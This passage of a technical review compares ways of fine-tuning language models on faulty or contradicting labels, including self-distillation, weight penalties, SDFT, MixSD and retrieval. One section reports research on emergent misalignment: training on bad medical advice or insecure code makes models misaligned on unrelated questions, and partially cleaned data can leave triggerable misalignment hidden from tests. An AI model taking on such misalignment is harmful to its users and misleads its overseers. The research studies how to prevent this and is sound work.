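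More reasoning helps a model correct a mistake only if it has learned something that conflicts with that mistake. Checking against a second model is useful only when the two make different mistakes. Two models that are each wrong on 20 per cent of questions would both be wrong on 4 per cent if their errors were independent, but on 20 per cent if they were wrong on the same questions.

*CritICL* (2026) found that models of the same family fail in similar ways. It ranked types of mistake by how common they were, and the rank correlation between small models and a large one was 0.91 for Qwen and 0.88 for Llama. This is a good reason not to treat a larger model from the same family as an independent check. However, the figures don't measure how often two models would approve the same false label, because models can share types of mistake without giving the same wrong answers.

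ICM's 90.9 per cent on TruthfulQA shows that a model can often recognise a false claim that many people repeat. The dangerous cases are the false claims it can't recognise, and finding those requires the outside checks described earlier.

### Training on answers the model can recognise as false

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as harmful medical advice or insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This is called emergent misalignment. A capable model could often tell that the training answers are bad, so they are an extreme case of labels that are less reliable than the model.

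*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) varied the share of bad answers in sets of 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared once 25 per cent of the health advice, or 75 per cent of the code, was bad. But a pattern of internal activity that the paper calls a "toxic persona" had already strengthened at 5 per cent, when the models still passed the misalignment tests. This suggests that the model learns to answer as a certain kind of character as well as learning the false claims. If so, false labels that the model can't recognise as false should cause less misalignment, though they would still teach it errors.

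Some bad answers do much more harm than others. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selected 5 per cent of the bad data produced misalignment rates of up to 60 per cent, while a different 5 per cent produced 20 per cent. *Concept Influence* (2026) also found unequal effects in data that included bad medical advice and mistakes in school mathematics. A filter could therefore remove most of the bad answers and still miss the most harmful ones.

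Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice mixed with as many ordinary conversations. He then either deleted some of the bad examples or had another model correct their answers, and trained again. The table shows the percentage of coherent answers to 56 unrelated questions that a judge model rated as misaligned. It was 28.5% with the data unchanged.

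| Share of bad answers changed | After deletion (%) | After correction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4 | 24.8 |
| 25% | 26.8 | 19.5 |
| 50% | 26.3 | 14.1 |

Deletion barely helped, even when it removed half the bad advice. The gap between correction and deletion at 10 per cent could be chance, since each figure averages only three runs, but the other two gaps are clearer. Correction also beat deletion in a second model, Gemma-4-12B, and with bad financial advice.

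The comparison puts deletion at a slight disadvantage. All runs had the same number of updates, so the model saw each remaining bad answer more often after deletion. But this can't explain the whole gap, because misalignment was higher after deleting half of the bad answers than after correcting a quarter of them, even though deletion left fewer exposures to bad advice (about 4,600, compared with roughly 5,100).

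Much of the benefit came from adding good answers. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad examples and added correct answers to new medical questions, the rate was 23.1 per cent, between the rates for deletion and correction. Rewording the bad advice without correcting it didn't help. After a model had been trained on the bad advice, a short further round of training on corrections lowered the rate from 28.5 to 2.4 per cent, while the same amount of training on ordinary conversations lowered it to 14.9 per cent.

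Epifano cites two other attempts to filter the data, which had mixed results. In a 2025 study by Jaburi and colleagues, removing the most influential examples reduced misalignment. Lee and colleagues removed the 10 or 25 per cent of OLMo 3's fine-tuning documents most associated with each of seven unwanted behaviours, but for six of the behaviours this worked no better than removing documents at random.

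*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used predictions of a dataset's effects to decide what to remove. With GPT-4.1, a misalignment score rose by 0.09 after training on the filtered data and by 0.13 after training on the unfiltered data, a difference within the margin of error. Training on a random half of the data raised the score by 0.21.

Filtering can fail completely when answers that look fine also carry the bad influence. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and learns from the probabilities a teacher model gives to them. When the teacher was misaligned, removing the student's misaligned answers before each update did not reduce misalignment. Llama's misalignment rate was 39.6 per cent with the filter and 39.3 per cent without it.

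Removing all the bad answers before training could still work, since a model can't learn from examples it never sees, but finding them all is difficult. Tests after partial cleaning can also make a model look safer than it is. Epifano cites a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues in which diluting bad data with good data removed misalignment on the standard questions, but prompts resembling the original training data could still trigger it.

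## Keeping the correct answers and limiting the damage

Sometimes the label is right and fine-tuning is meant to correct the model. If a model always answers Belmopan when the correct answer is Punta Gorda, removing the example leaves the error in place, self-labelling reinforces it, and a low weight slows the correction. The label has to stay, and the problem is teaching it without disturbing the model's other knowledge.

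Training on an example at full weight doesn't guarantee that the model learns its label. Across ten datasets, Xue and colleagues found that an average of 15.3 per cent of training examples remained unlearned after the training loss had settled.

### Penalising drift from an earlier copy

Kaplan and colleagues let the model learn every true label but penalise it for changing its predictions more than it needs to.

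1. Fine-tune the base model for one epoch on facts it already knows, so that it learns the question format.
2. Save a frozen copy of this model, called the teacher.
3. Continue training on all the facts, known and unknown, with a penalty for moving away from the teacher's probabilities.

The loss is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{NLL}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{\tau^2}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{KL}\big(P^{\tau}_{\text{teacher},t}\,\|\,P^{\tau}_{\theta,t}\big)$$

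The NLL term trains on the true label as usual, and λ sets the weight of the KL penalty. The temperature τ divides the logits before the softmax. Kaplan and colleagues used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5. This value of τ makes the most probable token even more probable.

They call the method self-distillation, but it isn't self-labelling. With τ at 1, as Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning*, show, adding such a penalty is equivalent to training towards a blend of the label and the reference model's prediction q:

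$$r(v) = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,q(v) + \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,\mathbb{1}[v = y]$$

Suppose the teacher gives Belmopan a probability of 0.94 and Punta Gorda 0.05. Self-labelling would set the target to Belmopan alone. With λ = 1, the blend gives 0.525 to Punta Gorda, the correct answer, and 0.47 to Belmopan. At Kaplan and colleagues' lower temperature, the two terms balance when Punta Gorda's probability reaches about 0.63.

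On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on held-out known facts ended about 2 points below its peak of 93 per cent, compared with 15 points below after ordinary fine-tuning. The model still learned 93.4 per cent of the new facts, compared with 94.6 per cent under ordinary fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, held-out accuracy ended at around 95 per cent instead of 85 or 86. The benefit was larger on MaybeKnown facts, where the 1.5B model kept about 58 per cent accuracy instead of 43. There was no benefit on WeaklyKnown facts.

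Using the untouched base model as the teacher made new facts much slower to learn and gave the lowest held-out accuracy of all the versions, perhaps because the penalty also hindered learning the format. The later a teacher was saved after the first epoch, the worse the results were. A smaller λ allowed more forgetting, and λ = 1.5 reduced forgetting but made learning much slower.

A strong penalty is riskier for contrary beliefs than for missing facts. With λ = 1.5 and τ = 1, the blend in the example gives Punta Gorda 0.43 and Belmopan 0.56, so the model would keep its old answer however long it trained on that question. If the teacher spread its probability evenly over 20 towns, Punta Gorda would still get 0.43, but no other town would get more than 0.03. When there are two possible answers and the teacher is completely certain of the one that contradicts the label, the label gets the higher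 probability only if λ times τ is below 1. Kaplan and colleagues' default gives 0.5, which is below this limit, but their Unknown facts include both guesses and contrary beliefs, and they did not report the two separately.

### Limiting changes to the weights

Kaplan and colleagues compared this penalty with methods that restrict the model's weights instead of its predictions. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) puts the heaviest penalty on changes to the weights that seem to matter most for old knowledge. The figures are percentage accuracies for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and each weight penalty and LoRA are shown at their best settings.

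| Method | Held-out known facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Weight decay | 80.4 | 90.9 |
| Penalty on distance from earlier weights | 80.9 | 94.9 |
| EWC | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4 | 94.8 |
| Self-distillation | 90.8 | 93.4 |
| Training the feed-forward layers only | 78.2 | 94.1 |
| Training the attention layers only | 93.1 | 1.0 |

None of the weight penalties worked nearly as well as self-distillation. Making EWC stronger raised held-out accuracy to 86.9 per cent, but the model then learned only 44.4 per cent of the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues attribute this to weight penalties limiting the size of a change regardless of which answers it disturbs. The comparison puts EWC at a slight disadvantage because it needs data from the original training, for which they had to substitute a sample of the known fine-tuning facts.

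Training only the attention layers preserved the most knowledge because the model learned almost no new facts. It still answered 94.6 per cent of the known training questions correctly, so it had learned the format. Selective freezing therefore suits datasets meant to teach a format or style rather than facts, but it is useless when the labels are corrections.

Larger models also need more of their weights frozen. On the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, training all the attention weights still caused forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues had to restrict training to one matrix in each attention layer, such as the key or value matrix, to get the same protection.

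### The test on ordinary instructions

Kaplan and colleagues tested the remedies on less artificial data, the 15,000 Alpaca examples, without first sorting the examples by what the model knew. They measured accuracy on known facts after five epochs. The instruction score is the share of answers that a judge model preferred to reference answers, measured at the fourth epoch.

| Method | Instruction score (%) | Known facts (%) | Below the highest accuracy in any run (points) |
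|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 38.8 | 82.0 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5 | 79.5 | 7.4 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3 | 85.2 | 1.7 |
| Attention layers only | 47.2 | 86.0 | 0.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning reached the highest accuracy of any run after its third epoch, so stopping there would have protected the known facts as well as either remedy did, if someone had been tracking accuracy on them. The stopping point matters less with self-distillation and freezing, since accuracy was still near its best at the end of both runs. The differences in instruction score are mostly too small to interpret, as the test had only 200 instructions and the untuned model's score varied by 2 points between runs. The test also doesn't measure whether the models learned any new facts from Alpaca.

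### A penalty that varies with the answer

Li, Liang and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not protect a model's other abilities. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on 1,000 records of an AI agent fixing software, then tested it on similar repairs and on three other skills. The table gives the number of problems solved within three attempts.

| Method | Software repairs (of 89) | Science questions (of 198) | Tool use (of 200) | Programming (of 120) |
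|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 54 | 151 | 111 | 60 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59 | 133 | 100 | 48 |
| With a KL penalty | 57 | 130 | 105 | 44 |
| PG-SFT | 59 | 150 | 111 | 61 |
| Same blend for every token | 50 | 140 | 114 | 72 |

Their own method, PG-SFT (privilege-guided SFT), uses the blended target from earlier but chooses a new blend for each step the agent takes. The untuned model scores the step's tokens twice, once normally and once with a hint that reveals the action the agent is about to take. If b_t is the normal probability of token t and s_t its probability with the hint, then

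$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_t \max(s_t - b_t,\,0)}{\sum_t (1 - b_t)}, \qquad r(v) = (1-\alpha)\,q(v) + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[v = y]$$

Suppose a step has two tokens with normal probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, and the hint raises the first to 0.8 and leaves the second unchanged. Then α is 0.6/1.3, or 0.46, and the first token's target probability is 0.2 + 0.46 × 0.8 = 0.57. The model learns a step almost in full when the hint makes it easy to predict, but if the wording is still hard to predict with the hint, the target stays close to what the model would have written anyway.

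In the last row of the table, every token had an α of 0.35, about the average for PG-SFT. Li, Liang and colleagues take the fixed blend's weaker results on repairs and science as evidence that the blend has to vary. The evidence is mixed, because the fixed blend did better on programming and slightly better on tool use, and a gap of a few repairs out of 89 could be due to chance.

The fixed blend is a much stronger form of their ordinary KL penalty, and it also suggests why that penalty failed. It kept the model's average KL divergence from the original at 0.006, compared with 0.043 for the penalty in the main comparison and 0.073 for ordinary fine-tuning. The stronger penalty preserved more of all three other skills but left the model no better at repairs than before. Kaplan and colleagues got better results with facts, possibly because their teacher had already learned the format, whereas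 Li, Liang and colleagues kept the model close to its untuned version.

Nobody seems to have tried PG-SFT on factual corrections, and it may not help much with short ones. If the hint were the answer itself, it would raise the probability of "Punta Gorda" from 0.05 to perhaps 0.99. α would then be about 0.99, making the training nearly the same as ordinary fine-tuning. The method should help more with long answers, where the model could learn the correction without learning the surrounding style.

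### Training on the model's own text

Training is on-policy when the model learns from answers it has just written. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning and on-policy reinforcement learning of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use. When both methods reached the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left the model's other abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning changed them more.

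They traced the difference to how far each method moved the model's predictions on the new task. In a small network that sorted digits into odd and even, the KL divergence from the original model explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change explained 34 to 58 per cent. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71 per cent. In the small network, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when it used the fully correct labels closest to the network's own predictions.

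The rule has at least one exception. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier ability than a fine-tuned one despite having the larger KL divergence.

This advantage is smaller when the training corrects a fact. Mathematics problems have many correct solutions, and on-policy training finds one near what the model already writes, but the capital of Toledo District has only one correct answer, Punta Gorda. If the model gives that answer a probability of 0.05, always answering correctly means a KL divergence of at least −log 0.05, or 3.0 nats, from its original answers to the question. Reinforcement learning may also never sample the correct answer. Eight samples include it at least once 34 per cent of the time when its probability is 0.05, but less than 1 per cent of the time when it is 0.001.

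*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gets around this with SDFT (self-distillation fine-tuning), in which the teacher is the same model with the correct answer in its prompt. The student sees only the question and writes its own response, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. This teacher supplies the new fact, whereas Kaplan and colleagues' teacher keeps the model close to its old predictions.

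Researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its training data ended. Indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, depended on the new facts without naming the event.

| Method | All details right (%) | Some correct information, no errors (%) | Indirect questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9 | 37 | 7 |
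| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| SDFT | 89 | 100 | 98 |
| Untuned, with the right article in the prompt | 91 | 100 | 100 |

These were missing facts, so the model had no earlier belief to give up. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing contrary beliefs. It reports 1,200 training runs on two models, and two of its five tasks contradicted what the models had learned. One used arithmetic in base nine and the other turned the compass through 90 degrees. On these tasks, models learned much more from text written by the teacher than from their own, with almost no extra forgetting. This is probably because the teacher has little to correct once a student has begun calculating in base ten. Ordinary fine-tuning still taught most tasks best, but it damaged other abilities more. A rule that covers thousands of examples is easier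 to learn than a single fact, such as a country's capital, so the result may not fully apply to facts.

*MixSD* (2026) builds each training answer by drawing every token at random from either the model with the new fact in its prompt (the teacher) or the model without it (the student). Before training, Qwen3-8B averaged 72.2 per cent on five general benchmarks. After it learned a set of invented facts, its average was 46.1 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning, 61.8 with on-policy self-distillation and 72.4 with an even mix of teacher and student tokens. Recall of the new facts was 97 per cent or higher with all three methods. On Qwen3-1.7B, on-policy self-distillation did more damage than ordinary fine-tuning, with averages of 5.1 and 14.3 per cent respectively.

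Facts that contradict the model's beliefs would be a harder test for this method. If the model gives Belmopan a probability of 0.94 without the fact in its prompt, an even mix of tokens generated with and without the fact puts Belmopan into the training answer nearly half the time. Even with invented facts, recall fell to between 71 and 85 per cent when 70 per cent of the tokens came from the model without the fact.

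Two later studies suggest checking whether on-policy training is worthwhile. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) reports that training Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry lowered its general average by about 6.6 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 4.5 with on-policy training, but Qwen3-4B lost little with any method. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on tests with facts stored as arbitrary pairs in a lookup table. This need not contradict the SDFT results, because SDFT's teacher is given the relevant fact with every question.

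### Supplying the facts in the prompt

Another way to keep a true label is to make it unsurprising to the model. For each question their models had got wrong, Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write out the knowledge needed to answer it, then added that knowledge to the training prompt. Averaged over three models and all three kinds of test, accuracy rose from 35.59 to 42.79 per cent. Accuracy fell in only one case, Mistral-7B on questions from the training dataset, from 38.77 to 37.22 per cent.

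Self-labelling averaged 43.4 per cent for the same three models, so supplying the facts protected them about as well without any false labels. Supplying the facts also puts the right answer in the prompt, so training no longer rewards a model for rejecting whatever answer it would have chosen.

But this teaches a model to use a fact given in the prompt, not to recall it. A model that has learned to answer "Punta Gorda" when the prompt says that Punta Gorda is the capital may well answer "Belmopan" again when the prompt doesn't say so. The method suits systems that will supply the same kind of information to users, and datasets meant to teach a way of answering.

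### Continued pretraining on the disputed facts

Xue and colleagues tried to change what the model believed before fine-tuning it. They retrieved reliable material about the facts where the data contradicted the model's beliefs, and resumed pretraining on a mixture of 20 per cent retrieved text and 80 per cent general text. The general text was meant to protect the model's other abilities. They then repeated the fine-tuning on the original data.

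When the fine-tuning data conflicted with what the model believed, the procedure raised accuracy by 1.6 to 2.8 points across four models and four question sets. When the model lacked the knowledge, the same procedure raised accuracy by 9.4 to 14.1 points on medical, legal and financial tests, while extra epochs of fine-tuning barely helped. The tests differ, so the two sets of gains can't safely be compared directly, but the gains for conflicts are clearly modest. LLaMA2 7B, for example, went from 58.9 to 61.4 per cent on medical questions.

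Earlier work reviewed in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) found that it helps to express new information in many different ways. Continued pretraining did badly on the 2025 disasters, where the model saw only the articles themselves. The model will also learn any errors in the retrieved text.

### Costs and signs of failure

The one-third figure in the table is an estimate, based on a backward pass taking about twice as much compute as a forward pass.

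| Method | Extra cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation with a frozen teacher | A second copy of the model in memory and about a third more computation | The model keeps its old answer to the corrected questions |
| Training attention layers only | None | The model doesn't learn the corrections, or a larger model still forgets |
| PG-SFT | Two extra scoring runs, and a target covering the whole vocabulary for every token | The model is no better at the target task than before |
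| SDFT | About 2.5 times the computation and 4 times the training time | Answers open with "Based on the text" when there is no text |
| Facts in the prompt | Writing or finding the facts, and longer prompts | Answers are right with the fact supplied and wrong without it |
| Continued pretraining | Retrieval, five times as much text as the retrieved material alone, and a second fine-tuning run | The model still can't answer questions about the new material |

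Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues suppressed the stray openings by ignoring the loss on the first few tokens. Their method also depends on how well the model learns from its prompt. On science questions, it scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points higher with a 7-billion-parameter model and 7 points higher with a 14-billion-parameter model.

A model may learn all the facts it was missing and none of the corrections to what it already believed. Average accuracy on new facts can hide this failure, which is the one that matters most here, so it is better to score separately the questions on which the model held a contrary belief, with some of them reworded.

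### When to look the answer up instead

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection of documents when a user asks a question and puts the relevant passages in the prompt. The facts stay outside the model's weights, so developers can correct one by editing a document, without having to overwrite a belief. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) points out that knowledge held in weights is expensive to update and hard to trace to a source. Retrieval is therefore usually the better choice for facts that change often, such as prices or laws, and for answers that need a citation.

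In the test on 2025 disasters, the untuned model with the right article in its prompt beat every trained version, though SDFT came within 2 points. That set-up always supplied the correct article, which no real search does. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) warns that if a search finds the wrong passage, the model will faithfully quote it. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds that searches can miss part of the evidence, especially when it is scattered over many documents, and that the prompt has limited space for the passages they find. Training makes more sense for stable facts that users need constantly, or when the system can't run a search.

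Combining the two takes care because fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to use what it retrieves. *MixSD* tested this by putting the relevant facts in the prompt among 50 others. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B answered every question correctly. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts, it answered only 9 per cent correctly, even though it could recite 99 per cent of them from memory. Qwen3-8B fell from 98 to 77 per cent, while a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 84 to 96.
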